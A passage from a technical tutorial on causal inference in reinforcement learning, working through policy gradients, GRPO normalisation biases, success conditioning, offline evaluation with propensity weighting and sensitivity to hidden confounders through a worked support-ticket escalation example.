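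The inclination is valuable because it reveals something about the confounder. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose to stop the agent just before it acts, note what it was about to do, and only then randomise. With x for the intended action, the agent should choose the action a that maximises

E[Y_a | X = x]

where Y_a is the outcome if it takes a. They call this the regret decision criterion. Part of the table comes from simply watching people, since gamblers who follow their inclination show what following it pays. The rest needs the experiment. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 2015 algorithm does just this: it takes the follow-your-inclination cells from observation and learns the others from scratch. The ordinary version, which ignores inclinations, keeps losing reward at a constant rate however long it runs.

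The same problem can arise in cases less contrived than the casino, which chose its payouts to produce an exact tie. If escalation in the ticket example still raised the resolution rate of hard tickets by ten points but lowered that of easy ones by ten, a coin-flip experiment would find a 55% resolution rate for both actions. The developer might conclude that escalation is useless. If the developer split the same data by the agent's intended action, they would find that escalation gains eight points when the agent intended to escalate and loses eight when it intended to answer. The agent should therefore take its intended action, which would resolve 59% of tickets. Saving the intended action is easy with a software agent, but the developer has to do it before the coin overrides the choice. The split also goes out of date when the agent changes, since a retrained agent may choose to escalate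 different tickets.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, build the idea into a general theory of decisions that take the agent's first intention into account. They also show that it can matter which step of a process an experimenter controls. In one example, a first switch X₁ influences a second switch X₂, which influences the result Y. A hidden coin U affects both X₂ and Y:

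X₂ = X₁ ⊕ U, Y = X₂ ⊕ U

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. An experimenter who sets both switches gets Y = 1 half the time, whatever the settings and however many trials they run. Setting only X₁ to 1 gives Y = 1 every time, because X₂ then responds to the hidden coin and cancels its effect. For an agent, X₁ might be an instruction and X₂ the agent's own response to what it sees, so an experiment that dictated the response would remove what made the instruction work. Leaving the second step alone isn't always better, however. If Y is instead the ordinary sum X₂ + U, setting X₂ to 1 yields 1.5 on average, and setting only X₁ yields 1. The two cases have the same causal diagram, so the experimenter has to try both kinds of control to find out which is better.

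## Training an agent on the outcomes of its own actions

Most reinforcement learning already includes the randomisation that a decision market has to add. The policy gives each action a probability, a random number generator picks one, and the training program has the probability that was used. If the developer trains on the outcomes of those same actions, known as own trials or on-policy data, the standard learning rule estimates causal effects. In the support ticket example, it needs no adjustment for difficulty.

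### The policy gradient

Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a after observing s, and θ for the numbers inside the policy that training can change, such as the weights of a neural network. For a single decision, the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_a π(a | s) E[Y | s, do(a)]

Training changes θ slightly in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Only π depends on θ, so

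∇J = Σ_s P(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) E[Y | s, do(a)]

The program doesn't know these expectations. But ∇π equals π × ∇log π, and this substitution turns the sum into an average over what the agent does:

∇J = E[Y × ∇log π(A | s)]

The program can therefore sample an action A, wait for the result Y, and multiply Y by the gradient of the log-probability of A. Williams published this rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the version for attempts with many steps. The probability of a whole attempt is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ, so the developer doesn't need a model of how customers or websites behave.

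For hard tickets, let e be the probability of escalation, now 0.9. The derivative of log π with respect to e is 1/e when the agent escalates and −1/(1 − e) when it answers. Each resolved escalation therefore counts +1/0.9 and each resolved answer −1/0.1. Over the 500 hard tickets, this gives 180/0.9 − 15/0.1 = 200 − 150 = +50, or +0.10 per ticket, which is the true benefit of escalating. The easy tickets give 45/0.1 − 360/0.9 = +50. The derivative of the logarithm already includes the division by the propensity, which was a separate step when the developer analysed a randomised experiment. An agent trained this way learns to escalate more of both kinds, even though the raw resolution rate is still 30 percentage points lower for the tickets it escalates than for those it answers.

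### Why nothing hidden influences the sampled action

The derivation uses the causal expectation, but the program only records an action's results in cases where the agent chose it. Among tickets that give the policy the same input, only a random number decides whether the agent escalates or answers, and that number has no other connection to the customer. The choice is therefore randomised, as in an experiment, so the expected result in the cases where the agent chose an action equals the causal expectation for that action.

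*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) makes this argument formally. If a learner observes every direct cause of an action, the conditional and causal expectations are equal given those observations. An agent learning from its own experience meets this condition because its observations are what caused its actions, but an outside observer may not see all of those causes.

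In one example, a hockey player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot goes in only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unwell. The player is injured half the time, and the goalkeeper is unwell half the time. A coach who can't see the player's health observes that half of close shots score. If the coach ordered close shots regardless of the player's health, only a quarter would score, so the coach would overestimate the chance of scoring. The player knows about the injury and doesn't make this mistake.

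Own trials still need positivity, however. This player never shoots when injured, so experience contains nothing about what an injured shot would do.

An agent's own trials also give only an average effect for tickets that look alike. They don't show what would have happened to a particular ticket if the agent had acted differently. Schulte and Poupart show that such hindsight questions need a causal model even when the agent learns from its own experience. Suppose the agent escalated a hard ticket and the specialist failed. Success rates of 40% for escalating and 30% for answering are compatible with any chance from 0 to 50% that an answer would have resolved that ticket.

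Training an agent on its own trials estimates how its actions affect the reward, whatever the reward measures. This training therefore doesn't correct a predictor that scores escalation 0.45 and answering 0.75, because answering does cause a higher reward.

### Fresh samples, randomness and a suitable baseline

The formula must use the probabilities of the policy that chose the actions. Suppose, contrary to the running example, that escalating resolves 30% of hard tickets and answering resolves 40%. If an agent escalates 90% of 500 hard tickets and answers the rest, it resolves 135 by escalating and 20 by answering. The correct sum is 135/0.9 − 20/0.1 = −50, so training discourages escalation. But if the agent now escalates 50% of hard tickets and the program applies that probability to the old tickets, the sum is 135/0.5 − 20/0.5 = +230, and training reinforces the harmful action because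 it used to be common.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that reuses each batch of attempts for several updates. Because the policy changes with each update, PPO multiplies each action's credit by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. It also removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. These corrections are enough for data a few updates old, but records from other agents and people need further corrections.

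Learning slows as the policy becomes more certain. If training adjusts the log-odds of escalating, as it typically does in a neural network, the average update for a ten-point benefit is e(1 − e) × 0.10, where e is the probability of escalating. That is 0.025 when the agent escalates half the time, 0.009 at 90%, and about 0.001 at 99%. An agent that almost always answers hard tickets will therefore be slow to learn that it should escalate them, and it will never learn this if it always answers them.

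The baseline, the expected outcome that the program subtracts before it credits an action, must not depend on the action. Shen and colleagues prove that subtracting any quantity fixed before the action leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1 for every θ, so their derivatives with respect to θ add up to zero. The baseline's contribution to the average update is the baseline times this sum, so it is also zero.

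A crude baseline can still work even when it gives the better action a negative score. If the program subtracts the overall success rate of 0.60 from every result, escalating a hard ticket to a specialist scores 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 on average. Answering a hard ticket scores −0.30, so escalation is still ahead by 0.10 and becomes more likely.

A better baseline reduces noise. The agent resolves 81% of easy tickets, and subtracting 0.81 from their results cuts the variance of the estimated effect of escalation by a factor of more than eight compared with using no baseline. After the subtraction, the average result for each action is its advantage, which is +0.09 for escalating an easy ticket and −0.01 for answering one. For hard tickets, the baseline is 0.39, and the advantages are +0.01 for escalating and −0.09 for answering. The more common action always has the advantage closer to zero because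 it contributes most of the results in the average.

Suppose the developer tries to make the comparison fairer to escalation by subtracting from each outcome the average for the action taken, 0.45 for escalated tickets and 0.75 for answered ones. Escalation's apparent benefit then rises from 10 points to 40 on both kinds of ticket, an error equal to the 30-point difference between the two baselines. A baseline can cause the same kind of error if it uses something the action may have changed, such as the customer's mood after the reply.

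### Comparing several attempts at one prompt

PPO usually estimates the baseline with a second neural network, the critic, which can be as large as the model in training. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its R1 reasoning model, does without the critic. The program samples G answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and sets

advantage of answer i = (R_i − μ) / σ

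where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of an answer, roughly a word or part of a word, gets that answer's advantage. (How to divide credit among the steps of a long attempt is a separate problem.)

For an agent, this would mean handling the same ticket eight times and comparing the results. The ticket's difficulty is then the same in every attempt, and so is the customer's temper, even if the agent can't detect it. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a developer can repeat the task exactly. But a real customer can receive only one first reply, so the developer would have to simulate the customer, and the agent would then get credit for what works on the simulation.

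The group mean includes the answer's own reward, which has only a slight effect even though it seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) proves that, without the division by σ, the average update is exactly (G − 1)/G times the true gradient. With eight attempts, it points the same way and is 7/8 as long. Some developers instead use the mean reward of the other answers, a method called leave-one-out. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the two methods' advantages differ only by a factor of G/(G − 1).

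Dividing by σ changes what the model learns because σ differs between prompts. If seven of eight answers succeed, σ is 0.33, and the division triples the advantages. If four succeed, σ is 0.5, and the division doubles them. This increases the first group's share of influence, but the evenly split group still has more. Advantages in the evenly split group have an average size of 1, compared with 0.66 in the first group, where the single failure gets −2.65 and each success gets +0.38. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the formula as giving nearly decided prompts the largest advantages, which is true of the single failure but not of the seven successes.

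Dividing by σ can reverse whether training encourages a habit that affects several kinds of prompt. Suppose the support agent can't tell easy tickets from hard ones and asks for a screenshot half the time. Asking raises success on hard tickets from 50% to 60% and lowers it on easy ones from 98% to 90%. With equal numbers of each, asking raises overall success by one percentage point. In groups of eight, however, dividing by σ multiplies the weight of a change in the success rate by about 1.86 on hard tickets and 2.44 on easy ones. The 10-point gain then counts as 0.186 and the 8-point loss as 0.195, so training discourages asking for a screenshot.

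*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact form of this bias for very large groups. Training maximises 2 arcsin √p on each prompt instead of the success rate p, and the slope of this function is steepest where p is near 0 or 1. *SocialRL* (2026), a study of training models for conversation, proves that GRPO's average update approaches the true direction as the group size G grows, with an error proportional to 1/G. This does not contradict the screenshot example, because the proof treats the scale σ as a constant, while the bias in the example comes from combining prompts with different scales.

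*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division by interpreting it as an adaptive step size that is larger where rewards vary little. The division may make training faster or more stable, but it still slightly changes the objective.

GRPO's original formula also divides each answer's total credit by its length. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty that it would get in a 100-token wrong answer, so training favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified both biases and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes both divisions. It suggests that the length bias may partly explain why answers grew steadily longer during DeepSeek's R1-Zero training, which others had taken as a sign of improving reasoning. Several public implementations of PPO had the same length bias before GRPO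 existed.

Developers often drop groups in which every answer succeeds or every answer fails, because all the advantages in them are zero. In a more recent objection, *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the remaining groups, correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit on average, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. With eight attempts and a 10% chance of success, a correct answer gets an average advantage of +0.79 instead of +0.90.

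This doesn't send training in the wrong direction, because the dropped groups would have added nothing to the update. Leaving them out changes only the update's overall size, and almost all of the shortfall in this example is the harmless factor of 7/8. Yang and colleagues note that the group mean is unbiased before any groups are dropped. Their remedy, which adjusts the weights of prompts by difficulty, improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. It may have helped by making the model practise more on hard problems, which can be useful even if there was no error to correct.

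| Step | Effect on the average update |
| :--- | :--- |
| Subtract the mean of the other answers | None |
| Subtract the mean of the whole group | Shorter by (G − 1)/G, same direction |
| Drop groups that all succeed or all fail | Different overall size, same direction |
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | More weight on prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 |
| Divide by the length of the answer | Weaker penalty per token for long wrong answers |

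### Imitating successful attempts

An even simpler method is to collect attempts, discard the failures, and train the agent to imitate the rest. Language-model developers call this rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, uses the general name success conditioning and works out what it achieves. The new policy is

π₊(a | s) = P(A = a | s, success) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

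where π₀ is the policy that made the attempts, Q(s, a) is its success rate after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is its average success rate there. The second equality is Bayes' rule. An action that succeeds more often than average becomes more likely, in proportion to its success rate.

If the support agent can see how difficult each ticket is and imitates its own successes, its escalation rate rises from 90% to 0.9 × 0.40/0.39 = 92.3% on hard tickets and from 10% to 11.1% on easy ones. Both changes are in the right direction but small, and they raise overall resolution from 60% to 60.2%.

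Russo proves that exact success conditioning can never lower the success rate, and gives an identity for the size of the step. At every situation s,

(average advantage of π₊) / V(s) = Σ_a (π₊(a | s) − π₀(a | s))² / π₀(a | s) = (standard deviation of Q / mean of Q)²

where the standard deviation and mean are taken over the actions that π₀ would choose. The left side is the relative improvement from letting π₊ make one choice. The middle is a standard measure of how far the policy has moved, the chi-squared divergence. Russo calls the right side action-influence, because it measures how much the random choice of action affects success. For the hard tickets, all three equal 0.0059.

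Russo's simplest example has two actions, with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, and a policy that picks each half the time. Success conditioning changes the policy's probabilities of picking them to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. The best policy would reach 0.505, so one round closes 1% of the gap. The action-influence is 0.0001.

The identity lets developers use the old and new policies to compute how far the policy moved, without running the new one. A small movement means a small gain, though a larger gain may still have been possible. For example, an agent that always answers hard tickets itself has an action-influence of zero, no matter how much a specialist would help. Rare actions also recover slowly, because one round can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V(s), which is about 2.6 for hard tickets.

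In success conditioning, if the developer takes one small training step on the successes and then collects new attempts, the average step is exactly the REINFORCE policy gradient update divided by the success rate. If the developer takes more steps on the same successes, the agent moves towards π₊ instead. Russo's results describe that target and mostly don't cover errors from limited data and imperfect training.

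### When the successes come from a better-informed agent

The guarantee assumes that s contains everything the acting policy used. Russo warns that this assumption can fail when attempts come from a mixture of policies, in which case s may have to include the whole history of the attempt.

Suppose two agents handle login problems. One always sends a reset link and then tells the customer to click it. The other always issues a temporary code and then tells the customer to type it in. Both always succeed. A learner that imitates both but can't see its own first step will tell half its customers to click a link it never sent or type in a code it never issued. Its success rate is 50%, although every example it learned from was a success. If it can see its first step, it will give the right instruction every time.

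Suppose a learner sees only that a ticket has arrived, not how difficult it is, and imitates the successes of the original agent, which could read the message. To the learner, the records look like a mixture of two policies, one escalating 90% of tickets and the other 10%, with nothing to show which was acting. Of the 600 resolved tickets, 225 were escalated, so the learner escalates 37.5% of tickets, down from 50% in the records, even though escalation helps with every ticket. Tickets are resolved at a rate of 0.65 with escalation and 0.55 without, so the learner's overall resolution rate is 0.375 × 0.65 + 0.625 × 0.55 = 0.5875, below the original agent's 0.60.

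The learner recovers if it repeats the procedure on its own trials. Its choices no longer depend on difficulty, so the tickets it escalates and the tickets it answers have the same mix of easy and hard ones. Escalating then succeeds 65% of the time and answering 55%. Imitating its own successes raises its escalation rate from 37.5% to 0.375 × 0.65/0.5875, or about 41.5%, and its resolution rate from 58.75% to about 59.15%. Each round multiplies the odds of escalating by 0.65/0.55, so the escalation rate passes 50% in the fourth round but doesn't pass 95% until the twenty-first.

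A developer can introduce confounding by accident. If the agent uses a long set of instructions or the results of a database search, and the developer deletes them from the training examples to save space, the learner sees less than the agent did. This causes confounding even though both are copies of the same model. The simplest safeguard is to train on exactly the input the agent had when it acted.

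### Selecting for very high returns

Many results are a matter of degree, such as a satisfaction score or the time saved. To imitate successes, a developer must decide which returns, or total rewards, count as success. Russo gives one method that preserves the original goal, which is to scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and label each attempt a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. More often, developers keep every attempt with a return above a threshold, or the best few per cent.

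A threshold rewards actions for how often they produce very good results, regardless of their other results. Russo illustrates this with 100 actions that an agent tries equally often. One has an average return of 0.9, and its returns are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their returns cluster near 0 and near 1. The table shows one round of training if the returns of these 99 actions all follow a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which is in the middle of the range Russo uses.

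| What counts as success | Reliable action succeeds | Each volatile action succeeds | Reliable action's share after training |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Random label, probability equal to return | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Return above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Return above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

The agent initially chooses the reliable action 1% of the time. A threshold of 0.8 trains it faster than the faithful labels do, because the threshold separates the actions more sharply. With a threshold above roughly 0.97, the volatile actions pass more often than the reliable one, and training makes the agent worse. In the same way, a support agent could learn to offer every angry customer a bold guess at the fault, because a lucky guess earns the highest ratings.

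Pan and Schölkopf's split of returns into skill and luck explains the reversal. Without discounting of later rewards, their equation is

return = V(s₀) + Σ_t A(s_t, a_t) + Σ_t B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The three terms are the average return from the starting situation, the advantages of the agent's actions, and luck. Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as a second player, "nature". B is the advantage of nature's move, meaning how much better the next situation turned out than expected given the action. When the agent escalates a hard ticket and the specialist resolves it, the reward of 1 consists of 0.39 from the starting situation, 0.01 from the choice to escalate, and 0.60 from luck. If the specialist fails, luck is −0.40.

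Good and bad luck cancel out when the program uses the full return, but with a high threshold it counts the lucky outcomes of volatile actions and ignores the unlucky ones. More data won't correct this, because the threshold has changed the goal. The problem is smaller when a language model writes an answer and a fixed test marks it, since the same answer always gets the same mark, than when an agent deals with customers or changing websites, where the same action can lead to different outcomes.

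An earlier form of this problem arose with the Decision Transformer, a 2021 model that generates actions after being given a desired return. It appeared to avoid the usual methods of reinforcement learning, and the paper introducing it said that it "simply outputs the optimal actions". According to Russo, Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed in 2022 that finding the best policy this way requires strong assumptions. In the same year, Paster, McIlraith and Ba argued in *You Can't Count on Luck* that such models fail in environments that involve chance, because asking for a very high return selects lucky attempts. Russo attributes the failure to the mismatch between the threshold and the real goal. If the labels are faithful, the worst outcome of exact success conditioning is that the policy changes very little.

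### Confounding or a missing input?

An experiment in the causal reinforcement learning survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues seems to contradict the claim that an agent's own trials are free of confounding. It used four small tasks, which were an easy two-armed bandit, a hard two-armed bandit, a walk across a frozen lake, and a game of blackjack. In each episode, a hidden variable U is 0 or 1 with equal probability and determines the best behaviour. The agent gets a noisy hint about U at each step. Standard PPO succeeded in 60 to 87% of cases, and an "oracle" version that was given U succeeded in 98 to 99%.

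| Task | Standard PPO | PPO that infers U | PPO told U |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Two arms | 86.7% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Two arms, noisier hints | 60.1% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Frozen lake | 73.5% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Blackjack | 78.3% | 99.2% | 98.7% |

The survey attributes the poor results of standard PPO to confounded credit assignment. But U affects the agent's action only through the hints, which the agent observes. Among episodes with the same hint, the agent's choice depends on a random number independent of U, so the conditional and causal expectations are equal by the survey's own formulas. Standard PPO averages over both values of U, which gives the correct value of an action for an agent that doesn't observe U.

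Standard PPO lacks an input. The same problem arises in the variant of the ticket example where escalation helps with hard tickets and harms easy ones by the same amount. An agent without access to ticket difficulty resolves 55% of tickets whatever it does, while one with access resolves 60% by escalating only the hard ones. No change to the credit rule could bring the first agent to 60%.

The middle column of the table shows results for CAE-PPO, the survey's own method, which uses a network with memory to infer U from the episode so far. It does about as well as the version given U, and slightly better on three tasks. Those better results must come from differences in training, since no inference can contain more information about U than U itself. CAE-PPO also learns to infer U by training on its true values, which the program provides. A developer wouldn't have those values if the confounder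 were actually hidden.

The comparison leaves out standard PPO with memory and no access to U, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from remembering earlier steps. Memory could account for most of it. In the first task, each episode has 12 hints that are each right about 65% of the time. If the hints are independent, a majority vote identifies U in about 85% of episodes, and in only 63% with the noisier hints. Yet the inference network was right every time. It probably used the rewards it also receives, which can reveal the good arm. An ordinary agent with memory could learn from those rewards too.

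The same tasks would involve confounding if a learner without access to U trained on records of the agent that was told U. A developer can distinguish confounding from a lack of information by checking whether anything outside the learner's input influenced the recorded actions. If something did, the credit may be wrong, and the developer needs fresh trials or a causal correction. Otherwise, the credit is correct given the information available to the agent, and better results require more information or a better memory.

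Another experiment in the survey shows that an agent can fail even when it learns from its own trials. The agent has to balance a pole on a cart. Eight extra inputs reveal the best action during training but become noise in the test. Standard PPO's score fell from 416 in training to 15 in the test. It had assigned credit correctly in training, where following those inputs did keep the pole up. A version without the extra inputs scored 500 in both, but somebody had to know which inputs to remove.

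## Learning from records of other agents' and people's actions

A developer building a support agent may already have years of tickets handled by people or an earlier agent. Training on these records, which is called offline reinforcement learning, puts no customers at risk. The developer can also use them to estimate how well a new policy would have done, which is called off-policy evaluation. But people or another agent chose the actions in the records, perhaps for reasons that weren't recorded, so the records lack the protection against confounding that an agent gets from its own trials.

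Before estimating an action's effect, the developer establishes who chose each action and what they knew, lists the likely confounders, and then checks that every action sometimes occurs in every kind of case. After estimating the effect, the developer asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reverse the result.

### Who chose the action, and what they knew

Records of people's actions often leave out what those people knew. Staff who took a call heard how the customer sounded, but the record may contain only a category and a result. In hospitals, doctors withdraw some treatments when they move a dying patient to comfort care. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn that a policy learned from records of such decisions without adjustment may copy the withdrawals and give unsafe recommendations.

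A language model can help the developer list confounders. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that these models learn causal knowledge from scientific text because its writers understood the causes, and cites tests in which GPT-4 identified the direction of causation at rates well above chance. Such a model might suggest that staff escalate angry customers more often, but the developer has to ask the staff at this company whether they did so.

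### Variables to leave out

Adjusting for every recorded variable can make the estimate wrong. The customer's mood after the reply, for instance, may be a mediator, a variable through which the action changes the outcome. In an example from *DoWhy* (2021), a data scientist mistakes a mediator for a confounder, adjusts for it and estimates an effect of zero, with a narrow confidence interval, when the true effect is 10.

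A variable that both the action and something else influence is a collider, and adjusting for it can create an association that did not exist before. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates this with two unrelated diseases, either of which puts people in hospital. Among hospital patients, those with one disease are less likely to have the other. Now suppose tickets are escalated or answered by coin flip, and managers review every escalated ticket and every hard one. All the answered tickets in the reviewed set are hard, but only half of the escalated ones are. If the developer analyses only the reviewed tickets, escalation appears to succeed 65% of the time and answering 30%, a gap of 35 points. The true gap is ten points, which the developer could have estimated from the full set of tickets because escalation was random.

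A common rule is to adjust only for variables that were settled before the action. *Regression and Causality* (2020) shows that this rule sometimes excludes a variable that would help. Suppose an outage makes the agent escalate more and also slows customers' connections, and the slow connections make repairs fail. The developer measures connection speed only after the agent acts, but adjusting for it still removes the confounding because escalation doesn't affect the speed. The rule can also allow adjustment for a variable that adds bias, since *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) notes that some colliders precede the action. Researchers disagree about how much bias these colliders cause in practice.

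### Checking for overlap

Overlap, also called positivity, is one of the conditions for using the adjustment formula. If the old agent always escalated reports of a gas smell, those tickets lack overlap, and the developer should drop them from the comparison.

Adjusting for more confounders makes overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no variables divide the tickets into 1,024 kinds, so with 1,000 tickets many kinds would have no examples. When kinds have few examples, a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated success rate for each kind will often pick one whose rate is high only by luck. If an action succeeds 40% of the time and each kind has three examples of it, the action will have a perfect record in about 6% of kinds. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means choosing actions by the lower end of a confidence interval instead of by the estimate. Pessimism guards against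 errors from small samples but doesn't correct confounding, because a biased estimate can have a narrow interval.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity weighting is the division by each action's probability that also corrects a randomised experiment with uneven odds. To see why it works, let 1[A = a] be 1 for records with action a and 0 for the rest. Then

E[1[A = a] × Y / P(a | z)] = Σ_z P(z) × P(a | z) × E[Y | a, z] / P(a | z) = Σ_z P(z) E[Y | a, z]

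The propensities cancel, which leaves the adjustment formula. If the ticket records include difficulty, the observed escalation rates of 0.1 and 0.9 can serve as the propensities, and the estimates are again 0.65 for escalating and 0.55 for answering.

The method is noisy when some propensities are small. In a sample of 1,000 tickets, each easy ticket that the agent escalates and a specialist resolves has a weight of 10, so it adds one percentage point to the estimate for escalation. A hard one adds only 0.11 points. If the agent escalates 57 easy tickets instead of the expected 50, a difference that chance often produces, the estimate rises by about six points even though escalation works no better. With known propensities, the standard error is 6.6 points, compared with 3.0 if the agent had escalated each ticket with probability one half.

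Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tickets cancels much of this luck and reduces the standard error to about 3.1 points, but adds a slight bias in small samples. A developer can also choose better propensities before collecting the data. If the old agent had escalated 20% of easy tickets instead of 10%, the standard error of the simple weighted estimate would have been 4.5 points. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works out which propensities minimise the error of a later estimate, and considers how to do this without serving users much worse in the meantime.

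### Doubly robust estimation

A developer can also train a model q(a, z) to predict the outcome of each action and average its predictions over all tickets. Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods by using the weighted records to correct the model's errors:

estimate for a = average of { q(a, z) + 1[A = a] × (Y − q(a, z)) / e(a, z) }

where e(a, z) is the propensity that the developer uses. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied this older statistical technique to choosing actions from logs. The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are right. The table shows what happens in the ticket example when one or both leave out difficulty, so that the model predicts the raw averages and the propensities are all 0.5.

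| Predictions | Propensities | Escalating | Answering |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Include difficulty | Include difficulty | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Leave it out | Include difficulty | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Include difficulty | Leave it out | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Leave it out | Leave it out | 0.45 | 0.75 |

When the predictions and propensities are both right, the standard error for escalation falls to 2.5 points. Small mistakes in both cause little bias, because the bias in each kind of case is the product of the two errors. If a prediction is five points too high and a propensity is 10% too high, the bias is less than half a point. Double robustness gives the developer two chances to model a recorded confounder correctly, but it can't correct for a confounder that nobody recorded. The estimate in the last row of the table is therefore the same as the misleading raw comparison.

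### When nobody saved the propensities

Unlike the saved odds of a randomised choice, a propensity reconstructed from the records reflects only what the records contain. If they omit ticket difficulty, the reconstructed propensity is 0.5 for every ticket, and weighting by it leaves the unweighted figures of 0.45 and 0.75 unchanged.

Reconstruction can also be inaccurate. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) fitted classifiers to logs from a pilot study to estimate the probability that a language-model coach would choose each tool and reply style. The estimates differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for styles. An error of 0.15 can greatly distort the weight given to a rare action. If the true propensity is 0.25 and the classifier estimates 0.10, the record gets a weight of 10 instead of 4.

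A developer can compute the probability of text that a language model wrote by feeding it back into the same model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) cautions that how reliable this is depends on details of the provider's interface. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) does not use propensities. It treats the policy that produced the logs as unknown, trains a simulator of the environment on the logs, and runs the new agent in the simulator. The simulator can still learn any hidden confounding in the logs.

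*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) observes that standard off-policy evaluation focuses on whether the old policy tried each action often enough and assumes that outcomes are not confounded once the recorded context is taken into account.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Tan proposed in 2006, puts a number on the possible confounding. Let x be what the records contain and u what they leave out. The model assumes that

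1/Γ ≤ (odds of action a given x) / (odds of action a given x and u) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, knowing u could at most double or halve the odds of the action.

When the records omit ticket difficulty, escalation looks 30 percentage points worse than answering. Escalation failed on 55% of the tickets the agent escalated, and answering failed on 25% of the tickets it answered. Suppose a hidden factor changes the odds of escalation by a factor of 2.2 (Γ = 2.2). Escalation could then have failed on as few as 55/2.2 = 25% of the tickets the agent answered, and answering could have failed on as many as 25 × 2.2 = 55% of the tickets it escalated. Both actions would then succeed on 60% of all tickets, so the hidden factor could explain the whole gap if it predicts resolution well enough. Difficulty changes the odds of escalation ninefold. With Γ at 9, the effect of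 escalation could lie anywhere between −61 and +28 points, and the developer should conclude that the records don't show which action is better.

The data don't determine Γ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) says that policymakers set it based on their prior beliefs. One reasonable way to choose it is to measure how much the known confounders change the odds, then consider whether a hidden one could plausibly change them more.

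Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, train a policy to do as well as possible in the worst case that Γ allows. They tested it on simulated patients, measuring how much each policy improved the outcome over random treatment. With a true Γ of 2, ordinary weighting improved it by 1.31 and their method by 1.12, so guarding against the worst case reduced the improvement. With a true Γ of 6, ordinary weighting improved it by 0.09, the doubly robust method by 0.18 and their method by 0.89. Their method was given the correct Γ in these tests. In another test, it still beat the doubly robust method when given values from well below the true Γ to far above it.

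Hess and colleagues also tested their method on data from a real stroke trial. They deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. Their method found the best treatment policy with Γ set to 24. The deletions could have changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of at most about six (2.5 × 2.5), so the best setting was higher than the true strength of the confounding. The researchers could identify that setting only because they could use the full trial to measure how good each policy was.

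### Instruments and proxies

With the right extra variable, a developer can estimate the effect itself instead of a range. An instrument is something that changes the action, has no other influence on the outcome, and shares no causes with it. Suppose the support system lowers its threshold for escalation on randomly chosen days. On those days the agent escalates 60% of tickets instead of 50%, and 61% are resolved instead of 60%. The effect per escalated ticket is

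(0.61 − 0.60) / (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.10

or ten points, without any record of difficulty. Strictly, this is the effect on the tickets whose handling the threshold changed. If the company also puts its best specialists on duty on those days, the calculation credits escalation with their skill. It also needs a lot of data, because detecting a one-point difference between the two kinds of day takes about 75,000 tickets. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) offers a test for finding valid instruments in demonstration data, but the test has assumptions of its own, and the method may do worse when the confounder's influence changes over time.

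A proxy is a noisy sign of the confounder, so adjusting for a single proxy as if it were the confounder may remove little of the bias. Suppose an automatic label identifies difficulty correctly 80% of the time. Adjusting for the label changes escalation's apparent effect only from −30 points to −23.

Two proxies can do much better. The proximal method needs one, Z, that may influence the action but not the outcome, and another, W, that may influence the outcome but that the action can't affect. Given difficulty, Z and W must be unrelated, and both must vary enough with it. The developer then looks for a "bridge" function h that satisfies

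E[Y | a, Z] = Σ_w h(w, a) P(w | a, Z)

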